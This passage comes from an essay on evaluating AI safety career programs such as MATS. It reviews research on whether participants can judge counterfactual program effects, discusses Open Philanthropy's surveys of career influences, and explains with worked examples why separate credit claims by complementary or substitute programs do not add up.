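| Young women | 72% | +4 points | −$45 |

The program had small but clearly positive effects on employment for adult men and women. Its effect on earnings was clearly different from zero only for adult women. Young men had the worst earnings results, but they were more likely than adult men or women to say that the program had helped.

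Smith and colleagues also looked within these groups. They estimated each participant's benefit from the results of people with similar backgrounds, and found no consistent relationship between these estimates and the participants' answers. They then ranked participants and the control group by earnings and compared people at the same rank. Adult women's answers were positively related to the benefits estimated this way, but the answers of young men and young women tended to be negatively related to them.

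Participants with higher earnings, or whose earnings had risen since before the program, were more likely to say that it had helped. But in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, an early draft of the study, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006) reported that over half of those who had earned nothing in 18 months also said it had helped. People who had received more expensive services, such as classroom training, also gave more positive answers. Smith and colleagues suggested that people reason like amateur scientists, assuming that a costly service must have worked or that any improvement since the start must be due to the program.

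A more charitable explanation is that participants were answering a different question. The interviewers did not specify a period or say what to compare the program with, so someone could say yes because they expected a better job later. Members of the control group were also excluded only from JTPA and could look for training elsewhere. A participant who compared JTPA with no help at all might therefore have been right to report a larger benefit than the experiment found.

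A second experiment, on subsidised work for people such as former prisoners and long-term welfare recipients, also found essentially no relationship. The third, on Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare program with a time limit on benefits, found a modest one. Interviewers asked participants whether they agreed that, because of the limit, they "went to work sooner" than they otherwise would have. The question was about acceleration and named a specific event partly under the respondent's control. Smith and colleagues thought the wording might explain the better result, though the program and the people were different too.

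In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, McKenzie (2015) studied a Nigerian government competition that gave winners about $50,000 each to start or expand a business. He could measure the effect of winning because the organisers chose 729 of the winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists. Among those who had applied to start a business, winning raised the chance of running a business three years later by 37 percentage points.

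McKenzie then asked winners for the percent chance that they would be running a business today if they had not won (McKenzie 2015, *Youth Enterprise With Innovation in Nigeria (YouWiN!) Program Impact Evaluation 2011-2016*). He also asked how many employees they would have and what their monthly sales would be. He asked people who had lost the same questions, but told them to suppose they had won.

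In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016; journal version 2018) found that winners overestimated how much the prize had helped. Judging by what happened to the losers, the winners underestimated how likely they would have been to run a business without it. They also exaggerated its effect on the growth of their firms. The losers were reasonably accurate about whether winning would have put them in business, but greatly overestimated how much it would have made their firms grow. Asking for numbers made these errors measurable but did not eliminate them. The answers also failed to show which groups of participants had benefited most.

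However, Pamela Jakiela and her co-authors ran a trial in Kenya that offered young women either a cash grant or help starting a franchise business. They found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about the effects on their choice of occupation. People may therefore be able to judge whether a program changed the kind of work they do, even when they misjudge how successful it made them.

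In 2014, Mueller, Gaus and Rech introduced a method in which participants rate themselves as they are now and as they would be without the program. The difference is the estimated effect. They found that the method worked fairly well for attitudes and intentions. For *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (2018), Mueller and Gaus ran 40 small online trials with a seven-minute video about organ donation, and compared the method with a randomised control group each time. It gave accurate estimates for both attitudes and knowledge, regardless of participants' education or the order of the questions.

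This is encouraging, but viewers of a short video have an easy task because almost nothing else changes in seven minutes. Someone who remembers what they thought beforehand will give nearly the right answer. In an earlier study, Mueller and Gaus found the method less accurate for behaviour, which has many more causes.

Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, studied whether people distinguish "before" from "without" over a longer period. They recruited 81 graduate students in education who had been in their programs for an average of about two and a half years. Half rated their research ability as it was just before they joined, and the other half rated what it would be now if they had never joined. The two groups' ratings were virtually identical.

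Both groups may have been right, since someone who never goes to graduate school may learn little about research. Lam and Valencia had no control group outside the university to check this. We would also expect the same answers if the second group had ignored everything they might have learned elsewhere and only remembered how they started.

### What carries over to fellowships

AI safety careers are more like job training than the organ donation video. A researcher's job depends on any program they attended, but also on the state of the field, the people they happened to meet and which organisations were hiring. If alumni assume that their position without MATS would be the same as their position before it, they credit the program with two years of other learning, including anything they learned at another program.

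AI safety researchers may be better at answering this question than the JTPA participants were. Many are used to thinking about counterfactuals, and they often know which other programs were open to them. But nobody seems to have tested their answers against an experiment. Mueller and Gaus also found no benefit from education, although the task they used may have been too easy to show one.

The errors that Smith and colleagues found would matter most when comparing programs. If alumni judge a program by how well they are doing, programs that select people who would have succeeded anyway will get the most favorable answers. If alumni assume that expensive help must have worked, a three-month fellowship with housing and a stipend will get more credit than a reading group, even when the reading group made the bigger difference. Surveys that ask about many influences at once could have the same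 problem.

Alumni answers are better evidence about individual careers than about how programs rank. Alumni can report events that others can check, such as meeting a mentor and then giving up a job they had already accepted. But if they say only that they "probably" would not have entered the field, they are estimating what would have happened, and the answers from McKenzie's winners suggest that such estimates are too favourable to the program.

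### A better question

A better survey would fix the alternative and ask for numbers. MATS, for example, could ask its alumni three questions two years after a cohort ends:

1. Imagine that MATS had withdrawn your place just before the start, and that LASR, Pivotal, ARENA, SPAR and the company fellowships had all run as usual. What is the percent chance that you would have joined one of them within a year?
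2. In that situation, what is the percent chance that you would be working full-time on AI safety today?
3. If you would have found such work by now, how many months later would you have started?

Asking alumni to imagine that only their own place was withdrawn makes clear that the program still ran for everyone else. Answering the first question also makes them think about the other programs before they predict where they would be. Survey instructions should tell anyone who had already attended one of those programs to assume that they still attended it.

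The second question is based on a proposal by Smith and colleagues to ask for the percent chance of being employed without the program. Program staff can compare the average answer with the share of alumni who work in the field. If 80% of alumni work in the field, and on average they give themselves a 60% chance of doing so without MATS, their answers imply that MATS raised the share by 20 percentage points. The comparison has to include alumni who have left the field, because some of them might still be in it if they had taken another route.

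The third question measures acceleration. Suppose an alumna started her safety job 24 months ago. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be in the field by now without MATS, having started eight months later, and a 40% chance that she would not have started yet. MATS has then added an expected

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 24 = 14.4 months

of work so far. In the 2024 survey, she might have chosen "sped up by more than six months", "possibly no version", or both. The result depends on the date of the survey. If she would never have entered the field in the 40% case, the total after five years in the job would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 60 = 28.8 months. Programs should therefore state the period whenever they report a figure in months.

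Smith and colleagues also suggest a question that may work better for people who find it hard to put a probability on their own life. Respondents imagine that the program accepted 100 people like them but was unexpectedly cancelled for all 100, then estimate how many of those people would be employed today. A fellowship survey would again have to specify that the other programs went ahead and had places for some of the 100.

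None of this would stop alumni from giving MATS too much credit, but MATS could check how much they overstate its effect. McKenzie questioned the losers as well as the winners, and MATS could likewise look up what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected. If fellows think they would have had a 30% chance of a safety job after a rejection, but half of those applicants have one, the fellows are probably overestimating how much MATS helped them.

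## Asking people to divide credit among many influences

Even with better questions, MATS would learn only what its alumni think of MATS. SPAR and ARENA would need their own surveys, and the same person could tell each of the three that it had made the difference. Someone outside the programs could instead ask each researcher once about everything that influenced their career. The researcher would then have to weigh the programs against each other and against other influences, such as books and friends.

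Open Philanthropy tried this approach in a 2020 survey of 217 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work aimed at protecting the long-run future, which includes AI safety. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports the results and explains how they depended on the questions. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, guessed that the median respondent spent about three hours on it. MATS did not exist yet, so the survey is useful here mainly as a test of the method.

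### Four ways to measure influence

Open Philanthropy first asked people to brainstorm anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. Respondents picked the four factors that had mattered most before seeing a list of 34 influences connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The list included organisations, pieces of writing, local groups and online forums. Respondents rated each influence and then named the three that had helped them most.

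Rose turned the answers into four measures:

| Measure | What respondents did | What the percentage means |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named their four most important factors, without a list | Share of all factors named |
| Free-text mentions | Brainstormed freely | Share of respondents who mentioned the influence |
| Top influences | Named three, after seeing the list of 34 | Share of all influences named |
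| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 | Share of all points |

The top-factors question received 867 answers, and about 62% of them did not name a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion platform. People wrote things like "supportive family" or "medical school". These answers are a useful corrective to program reports, which rarely mention family, but they left few answers for any one organisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came third, fourth and fifth among the named influences. Fewer than 16 people chose each, so a handful of different answers could have changed the order.

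### One respondent's impact points

A rating of "slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The three matching levels of hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. People could use each of the two strongest ratings at most three times.

Suppose a researcher says that her local group helped a lot, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours helped, and LessWrong slightly helped. She has mixed feelings about CFAR, so she ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped". Rose averaged such answers, which gives CFAR

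(−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

She has given out 10 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 15 points, two-thirds of them to her local group.

Rose did not average these personal percentages. An influence's score was its points from all respondents, divided by the points that all respondents gave to all influences. This gives more say to people who rate generously. Suppose a second respondent says that three influences helped a lot and ten helped, for a total of 3 × 10 + 10 × 3 = 60 points, of which local groups get 3. Between these two people, local groups have

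(10 + 3) / (15 + 60) = 17%.

Averaging the two people's own percentages, 67% and 5%, would give local groups 36%. Neither method is wrong, but the earlier method counts the second respondent four times as heavily as the first.

The result also depends on the point values. Two people who say "helped a lot" outweigh six who say "helped", by 20 points to 18. If "helped a lot" were worth 8 points instead of 10, the six would outweigh the two. Rose acknowledged that readers might prefer other values.

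Rose also published a version of each measure that multiplied each respondent's points by a weight, based on Open Philanthropy's rough guess at how much good their career would do. OpenAI did much better with the weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer highly. A weighted score therefore reflects both respondents' opinions of an influence and Open Philanthropy's opinion of the respondents. Rose preferred the weighted scores, but only for readers who trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of people's careers.

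### Splitting credit by hand

Rose split some answers between two influences. If someone wrote that reading two authors had been important, each author got half a listing. When people named career coaching from 80,000 Hours, Rose gave half to the organisation and half to the coach.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CFAR jointly ran workshops and summer fellowships on AI risk. Rose split respondents' listings of these programs equally between the two organisations, as CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon had recommended. Salamon was well placed to know how the organisations shared the work, but the respondents themselves had said only that the program mattered.

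Analysts surveying people about today's programs would often have to decide how to split credit for a single answer. If an ARENA graduate says that "ARENA at LISA" changed their career, an analyst could give LISA half the credit, or a tenth, for providing the office and the people in it, and either split would be consistent with the answer. Splitting the credit ensures that the answer counts only once, but it doesn't show how much the office contributed, so analysts should publish their splits and show whether the rankings hold under different ones.

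### How the question changes the answer

The measures produced many of the same top influences but in different orders, and the biggest difference was between questions with and without a list. Local groups, including student groups, came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the two measures without a list, but fourth or seventh on the two with one. Open Philanthropy itself moved much further, from 13th or 15th without a list to first or second with one.

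Rose also checked 50 respondents in detail. About 20% of them named an organisation, piece of writing or discussion platform among their top four factors, but later preferred one they had not named when choosing their top three from the list. These answers are inconsistent, because anything among the four biggest influences on their life should also rank above any item they had not named.

Rose suspected that people shown a list answer the easier question of whether they like an organisation instead of whether it helped them. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten. Rose did not know which kind of answer was more accurate and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

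Open Philanthropy's result supports the first explanation, at least in its case. It asked the questions, could see who had answered, and funded much of the field. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking, partly because some people may have credited it for organisations it funded. The same problem could affect any program whose funder or staff run the survey. Giving the four measures equal weight does not remove the problem, because two of them rely on the same list.

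A more consistent finding across the measures was that influences differed less in impact than Rose and Zabel had thought they might. Before the survey, they had thought it plausible that a few efforts were over 100 times as effective as others. The best-scoring influences got about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. The scoring accounts for some of this evenness, because a respondent who owed their whole career to one program could give it only ten times as many points as one that had slightly helped.

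### Why the shares stop at 100%

Several programs' impact reports can each count the same person's whole career, but this kind of survey divides a fixed total among the influences. If someone names two programs among their four top factors, each program gets one of the 867 listings. The shares for top factors, top influences and impact points therefore each add up to 100% across all influences, including write-in answers. Free-text mentions are not divided this way, because someone who mentions ten influences counts towards the percentage for all ten.

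This limit comes from the arithmetic and does not mean that a share measures a program's causal effect. If a researcher says that SPAR and MATS both helped her a lot and that nothing else mattered, each program gets half of her points. The split is the same whether she needed both programs, could have managed with either one, or would have become a safety researcher without any program.

An influence's share also depends on what else is on the list. If analysts added a 35th influence and people gave it points, the percentages of the other 34 would fall, even though nobody's past had changed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, also divides a total without exceeding it, but unlike impact points, it is calculated from estimates of what would have happened with each combination of programs.

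Respondents may not have had a counterfactual in mind. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) studied how people assign responsibility when several contributions produce one outcome. They noted that such outcomes often have more causes than necessary, which makes it hard for counterfactual theories to explain these judgements. Open Philanthropy asked about replaceability, including whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of the four measures uses those answers.

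The results are also limited by who was surveyed. Rose and Zabel looked for people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently and whose work they expected to be valuable. People who attended a program and then lost interest were unlikely to be included. Negative ratings made up under 10% of the points for all but a few influences, but a program that put many people off the field could still have scored well among those who stayed.

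### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. The main published results are in Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds training programs, events, university groups and other efforts to bring people into the field. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

Of the 329 respondents, 60% named something the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. They did this without a list. The training programs were much less common answers than university groups:

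| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, so they can add up to far more than 100%. The full published table, counting each organisation once, contains 426 listings, which is already 129% of the 329 respondents. If every respondent named four influences, there were 1,316 listings in all, and MATS's six were about 0.5% of them. Readers need to convert one set of figures before comparing the 2023 percentages with the 2020 shares of top factors.

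The 2% for MATS is also a poor measure of its quality, because only people who had attended MATS or followed its work were likely to name it. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS had run only a few small cohorts by then. If 12 respondents had attended, as many as half of them may have considered it one of the four biggest influences on their career, but if 60 had attended, at most a tenth did. Coefficient Giving has not published the number of respondents who attended, so we can't tell whether MATS had a large effect on a few people or a small effect on many.

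Asya warned that the results may not be representative. Open Philanthropy had found some respondents through the organisations it was trying to assess, and people may have thought of programs it funded because they knew who was asking. Both would tend to raise the 60% figure. Asya said the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but did not publish the corrected figures.

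Asya relied on more than the survey when writing about training programs. The post lists courses, bootcamps and fellowships, such as BlueDot, MATS and ARENA, as one kind of work that tends to influence careers. Asya argues that programs and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas most writing and videos reach few people. Asya's tentative explanation is that people who have followed AI safety online start to see a career change as a real possibility when they meet others at a similar stage, especially in person.

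Asya also wrote that there were "massive amounts of evidence" for the kinds of work Kairos does: remote mentoring through SPAR, support for university groups, and workshops. The published evidence is strong that university groups matter to people who later work in the field, and several of the career stories in the post feature a workshop or retreat. There is little public evidence for remote mentoring. SPAR appears in neither the survey table nor the stories, but it was too new to feature much in 2023, so its absence is not evidence against it.

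### How people divide credit in their own words

The career stories show what happens when someone who has attended several programs tries to work out which ones mattered. Asya chose them as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of what is typical.

Ryan Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot and later became the program's chief executive, ranked seven influences. His university's effective altruism group came first, and a 2022 workshop on AI risk called Icecone came third. The MATS online reading group came fifth and the MATS research phase seventh. He did not list the AI Safety Fundamentals course, which he had also completed. If Kidd had answered only the top-four question, he would have given MATS no credit.

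Kidd ranked the research phase below a novel he read in high school, yet he also said that it "kicked off my career" and was crucial to his later work expanding MATS. Both can be true if he thinks the earlier influences made him the kind of person who would apply, but a count of top factors would record only those influences.

Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, did the ERA fellowship after someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told Brewer to apply, and then did GovAI's fellowship. When asked what mattered most, Brewer named the people in Oxford and the GovAI fellowship, and mentioned ERA only as something the people in Oxford had led to. But Brewer might not have got into GovAI without ERA. People can easily leave out a middle step when they remember how they became interested in the work and how they finally got good at it.

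Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, came closer to giving a counterfactual for each step. He thought Harvard's AI safety group was "fairly counterfactual", and that he probably wouldn't have his current job without a conversation with Redwood's chief executive at one of the group's retreats. He also considered an internship at Redwood necessary, and he got his through MATS. It is less clear that he needed MATS, because Redwood might have taken him on some other way.

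### What 40% of the credit would mean

Brewer also estimated having taken AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because of the people in Oxford. In a 2018 comment on Joey's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had argued that estimates of time are more useful than shares of credit. The researcher's forum account no longer exists. Founders Pledge had asked organisations how much credit they deserved for a change in policy and got answers like "40%", which the researcher did not understand. It had worked better to ask when the change would have happened without the organisation, though the researcher called this "obviously a very difficult question".

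Careers have the same problem. The alumna for whom MATS added an expected 14.4 of her 24 months in safety work could give it 60% of the credit, which is its share of those months. She could also give it 40%, which is the chance that she would not be in the field yet without it. After five years, the first figure could fall to 48%, or 28.8 of 60 months. If she answers only "40%", we cannot know which measure she used.

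The researcher also worried about giving credit to an organisation that made no difference. If 100 organisations campaign for a policy and any 50 would have been enough, dividing the credit equally gives each of them 1%. But the policy would still have passed if any one of them had not campaigned, so a donor who funded one campaign because of its 1% share would not have changed the outcome.

The comment was a reply to someone at 80,000 Hours, who had written that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change and usually treated its effect as a speed-up of six months to four years. That person answered that by 30% credit they had meant 30% of the counterfactual impact. This definition makes the number meaningful, provided that everyone uses it and says what the alternative was. But the person also conceded most of the objection by giving it, since "credit"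 then adds nothing to "counterfactual impact".

A better defence of the Open Philanthropy surveys is that they did not ask anyone for a percentage of the credit. People named influences or chose a rating, and the percentages describe those answers. For example, 25% of respondents named a university group. This shows what people in the field remember as important, and a funder can use it to decide which influences to investigate. The figure is misleading only if someone reads it as the share of careers that university groups caused.

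Asking for dates would also be hard with 34 influences, because each answer requires the respondent to imagine a different past, and the 2020 survey already took hours. A shorter survey could start with an open question about what mattered, then record every program the person attended, and ask for dates only for the two or three programs that seemed most important. Researchers could use the attendance records to count how many MATS alumni named MATS. The survey should also ask whether any earlier program helped the person get into a later one, so that it doesn't miss programs like ERA in Brewer's account.

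## Why separate credit claims do not add up

Even if every program knew exactly how much it had raised each participant's chance of becoming a safety researcher, and reported it without exaggeration, the programs' claims could add up to more than they had achieved together, or to much less. An invented example shows why, because we can specify the chances that nobody can observe in a real career.

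### A reading group, a bootcamp and a fellowship

Someone attends a reading group (G), then a bootcamp (B), then a fellowship (F). Their chance of becoming a safety researcher depends on which of these they attend:

| Programs attended | Chance of becoming a safety researcher |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| G | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 |
| F | 0.40 |
| G and B | 0.30 |
| G and F | 0.60 |
| B and F | 0.60 |
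| G, B and F | 0.80 |

To find a program's removal effect, we take it away and assume that the person still attends the other two:

- Reading group: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20
- Bootcamp: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20
- Fellowship: 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

The three programs' separate effects add up to 0.90. But removing all three lowers the chance from 0.80 to 0.10, so their joint effect is only 0.70.

If 100 people like this attend all three programs, about 80 become researchers. Ten of those would have done so anyway, so the programs together add 70 researchers to the field. Yet each program can correctly claim credit for the researchers the field would lack without it, which is 20 for the reading group, 20 for the bootcamp and 50 for the fellowship. These claims add up to 90, more than the total number of researchers. Merging the three alumni lists would remove any double-counting of people and give the correct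 total of 80, but the three effects would still add up to 90.

The extra 20 come from counting the benefits of combining programs twice. Alone, the reading group adds 0.10 to the chance, the bootcamp 0.10 and the fellowship 0.30, for a total of 0.50. Attending both the reading group and the fellowship adds a bonus of 0.10, as does attending both the bootcamp and the fellowship, so the joint effect of all three programs is 0.70. Removing either program in a pair also removes that pair's bonus, so each bonus is included in both programs' removal effects. The three removal effects therefore add up to 0.90.

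Programs that produce a bonus like this are complements, meaning each adds more when someone also attends the other. For example, a reading group might teach someone enough to choose a better project at the fellowship. The reading group and bootcamp are not complements here, because each adds the same amount with or without the other.

### Two fellowships that do the same job

Suppose someone attends two similar fellowships. Their chance of becoming a researcher is 0.10 with neither, 0.70 with just one, and 0.80 with both. Taking away either fellowship alone lowers the chance by 0.10, so the two reductions add up to 0.20, but taking away both lowers it by 0.70.

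These fellowships are substitutes, since each adds less when people also attend the other. Out of 100 people who attend both, each fellowship can claim credit for only 10 researchers, although together they have added 70. Someone who read the two claims separately might conclude that neither fellowship did much. Each claim would be correct, and they add up to 20, but closing both fellowships would leave the field with 70 fewer researchers.

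### The general rule

The joint effect can also be built up one program at a time. In the first example, the reading group raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.20, the bootcamp raises it to 0.30 and the fellowship raises it to 0.80:

0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.70.

A removal effect instead measures each program as if it had come last. When programs are complements, each adds at least as much in last place as it would earlier, so the removal effects add up to more than the joint effect. When programs are substitutes, each adds less in last place, so the removal effects add up to less than the joint effect. The sum equals the joint effect if no program changes what another adds.

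Game theorists describe the same pattern with players who join a group. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) covers supermodular games, in which a player adds at least as much to a group after others have joined it. Substitutes correspond to submodular games, in which a player adds at most as much after others have joined. But this comparison applies only when the larger group contains the smaller one, as *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) points out. If one person has done a bootcamp and another has done two reading groups, we can't tell from the number of programs which of them would gain less from a fellowship.

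A career can include both complements and substitutes. Someone might attend a reading group that makes a fellowship more useful, then a second fellowship that mostly repeats the first. The excess credit from the first pair could cancel the shortfall from the second, so the separate claims could add up to the joint effect even if the programs don't work independently.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count the deaths a risk factor causes. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) describes five people who died. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented three of the deaths, removing smoking would also have prevented three, and removing both would have prevented four. For at least two of these people, removing either risk would have been enough.

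*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) attributes 19.7% of deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone and 27.1% to the two in combination. By these estimates, ending smoking would prevent 46.8% of the deaths and ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6%. Together that makes 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3%, because the 27.1% is counted in both figures. Lee and Wu's method keeps the combined part separate, so their total never exceeds 100%, but it doesn't show how much of that part is due to smoking and how much to betel.

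### Savoie and Halstead

In the 2018 post on triple counting, Joey Savoie argued that overlapping claims like these mislead donors. If four organisations each spend $500 to persuade the same person to give $1,000 to charity, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie made the same point about Fortify Health, a new charity whose founders believed it would not exist without support from Savoie's organisation, Charity Science. The founders and Charity Science could each claim all of the impact, and early donors could claim some too.

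John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, replied a day later with *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, and afterwards put the argument more carefully in a comment on Savoie's post. He imagined a donor called Darren who gives $1 million because of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income. Darren is the only donor it influences. The apparent paradox depends on five premises:

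1. An agent's impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that agent had not existed.
2. Without Giving What We Can, Darren would have given nothing, so its impact is $1 million.
3. Without Darren, Giving What We Can would have raised nothing, so his impact is also $1 million.
4. Without either of them, charities would have received $1 million less, so their impact together is $1 million.
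5. The separate impacts of two agents must add up to their impact together.

The separate impacts add up to $2 million, but the joint impact is $1 million, so at least one premise must be false. Halstead rejected the assumption that separate impacts must add up to the joint impact, rather than the definition of impact.

His reason was that each of the three claims compares what happened with a different alternative. To measure the impact of Giving What We Can, we imagine a world where Darren exists but has never heard of it. To measure Darren's impact, we imagine that the organisation exists without him. To measure their joint impact, we imagine that neither exists. We can't combine the first two worlds to get the third, because Darren would have to be absent and also act as he would have without Giving What We Can.

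The same is true of the three programs. The reading group's effect is measured by comparing a chance of 0.80 with 0.60, the fellowship's by comparing 0.80 with 0.30, and the joint effect by comparing 0.80 with 0.10. These comparisons can all be correct, so Halstead is right that a claim isn't false just because it overlaps with another.

But this doesn't solve Savoie's problem. A donor who paid for all four organisations would still have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000, even if every report was true. Halstead agreed that a fund would be wrong to add up the impact of its grants this way. Another commenter suggested that Savoie was mainly asking organisations and donors to plan together, and gave a case where two donors who each maximised their own impact would achieve less in total. Halstead replied that he had probably misread the post's main emphasis and agreed "wholeheartedly" about coordination.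 The remaining dispute was mostly about whether an organisation is wrong to publish its own full effect. It isn't, as long as readers can tell what the organisation has compared itself with and know not to add the figure to others.

Savoie opens with a different mistake, in which World Health Organization teams' estimates of deaths from malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles added up to more than the total deaths in one country. Savoie praised the Global Burden of Disease study for correcting this. If each death has one main disease as its cause, those estimates should add up to no more than the total, just as a merged alumni list should count each person once. But the same study also estimates deaths by risk factor, and those estimates can overlap. Lee and Wu added up its 2017 figures for five causes of oesophageal cancer, including smoking and alcohol, and got 115.8% of the deaths.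 A program's claim that someone would not be in the field without it can overlap with other programs' claims in the same way.

### What the other programs would have done

Halstead also warned against assuming that everyone else would have carried on as before. The world with an organisation's work should be compared with one where it doesn't act and others respond to its absence. Those responses can make its effect larger or smaller.

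In the three-program example, we assumed that the person would have attended the fellowship even without the reading group. If the fellowship would instead have rejected them without the reading group, they would have attended only the bootcamp and had a 0.20 chance of becoming a researcher. The reading group's removal effect is then 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the three removal effects add up to 1.30. Early programs could have large removal effects by helping people get into later ones, even if they teach little that the later programs wouldn't.

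The opposite happens when a similar program would have admitted the same person if the fellowship had closed. The fellowship's removal effect could then fall from 0.50 to almost zero.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that the number of deaths we could prevent by ending obesity depends on how people lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction would affect health differently. The effect of closing MATS would likewise depend on whether its mentors moved to other fellowships.

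### When a true claim sounds like a share

Much of the confusion comes from the word "credit", because people expect contributors to share it. In *Charitable Matching and Moral Credit*, Nolan (2023) imagines a charity with 101 donors who give $100 each and promise to match everyone else's gift. Every donor could then claim their own $100 and another $10,000 in matched donations. Together, they would claim over $1 million, although the charity received $10,100. Nolan thinks it absurd that this arrangement could create so much extra moral credit.

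If all the donors would have withdrawn if any one of them had dropped out, each donor made a difference of $10,100. But this doesn't mean that each deserves credit for the full amount. Nolan suggests that people readily take credit for good actions they have influenced in others, but seldom think about how much credit they owe to those who influenced them. Program staff could easily do the same by counting what their alumni achieve later and overlooking what those alumni learned in earlier programs.

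Kairos's statement that many placements were "predominantly attributable" to its efforts is similarly ambiguous. If it means that Kairos deserves more than half of a fixed total of credit, no other program can claim the same for those people. But it could also mean that most of them would not be in the field without Kairos, and a fellowship could truthfully say that they would not be there without the fellowship either.

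### The reply from 80,000 Hours

The person at 80,000 Hours who mentioned the 30% limit and the speed-ups was replying to Savoie, and thought such overlaps were uncommon in practice. 80,000 Hours also sometimes allowed for other groups' costs. Without Charity Science, the founders of Fortify Health might have started something similar with another group's help, or done other valuable work. The person therefore thought separate claims would rarely add up to more than 100%.

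This is a reasonable defence of how 80,000 Hours measured its own impact, but careful claims by one organisation don't prevent the total across organisations from exceeding 100%. In the three-program example, 80 people become researchers. The reading group and the bootcamp each have an effect equal to 25% of those careers, which is below 30%, but the fellowship's effect is 62.5%, so the total is 112.5%.

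A total below 100% can also be too high. Suppose two programs each claim credit for 30% of the careers in a group of researchers, but half of the researchers would have entered the field without either program. The claims add up to 60%, but the programs' joint effect is only 50%. The right limit for the total is the joint effect, which is 100% only if nobody would have entered the field without the programs.

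Estimates of acceleration have the same problem. Suppose a researcher would have started AI safety work 18 months later without her reading group, 18 months later without her fellowship, and 24 months later without either. The two programs can claim 36 months between them, but together they brought her start forward by only 24.

The reply also depends on the organisations being substitutes, meaning that another organisation would often have done the same job. If this is common, their separate claims will add up to less than 100%, but they may also add up to much less than what the organisations achieve together. This would reassure someone worried about donors wasting money, but it could lead someone deciding whether the whole group is worth funding to undervalue it.

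### How to test this for AI safety programs

Studies of Head Start, the American preschool program for poor children, show how researchers can look for both patterns. In a national experiment that began in 2002, a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants got a place. The offer of a place raised children's test scores modestly, and the gains soon faded. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2015) points out that about a third of the children who lost the lottery went to other preschools. It estimates that Head Start had a large early effect on children who would otherwise have stayed at home, and a small one on those who would have attended another preschool. The modest average effect, which led many people to conclude that Head Start didn't work, was therefore compatible with preschool making a large difference.

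Head Start also seems to complement what comes after it. *Reducing Inequality through Dynamic Complementarity* (Johnson and Jackson, 2019) studied poor children whose access to Head Start and to well-funded schools depended on where and when they were born. Head Start and extra school spending each helped more when children got both. A fellowship could likewise substitute for other fellowships and complement a reading group. Data would be better than my guess here, and MATS could collect some by holding a lottery among applicants close to its admission threshold.

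MATS would follow the lottery's winners and losers for two years, recording their jobs and any other programs they attended. If many losers went to LASR or Pivotal and did about as well as the winners, the fellowships would look like substitutes. MATS could also check whether winning made a bigger difference to applicants who had already attended ARENA. If it did, that would suggest ARENA and MATS are complements, though ARENA graduates may differ from other applicants in ways that also affect how much they gain. ARENA could address this by filling some of its own places by lottery.

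Substitutes would be much easier to detect than complements if the effects were as large as in the invented examples. In the two-fellowship example, the first fellowship adds 0.60 to someone's chance and the second adds 0.10. A trial that randomly assigned people to one fellowship, the other, both or neither could probably detect this gap of 0.50 with fewer than 100 people. In the three-program example, the fellowship adds 0.30 on its own and 0.40 after the bootcamp. A similar trial would need about 2,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level. Even MATS admits far fewer people at a time, so programs would have to combine many cohorts.

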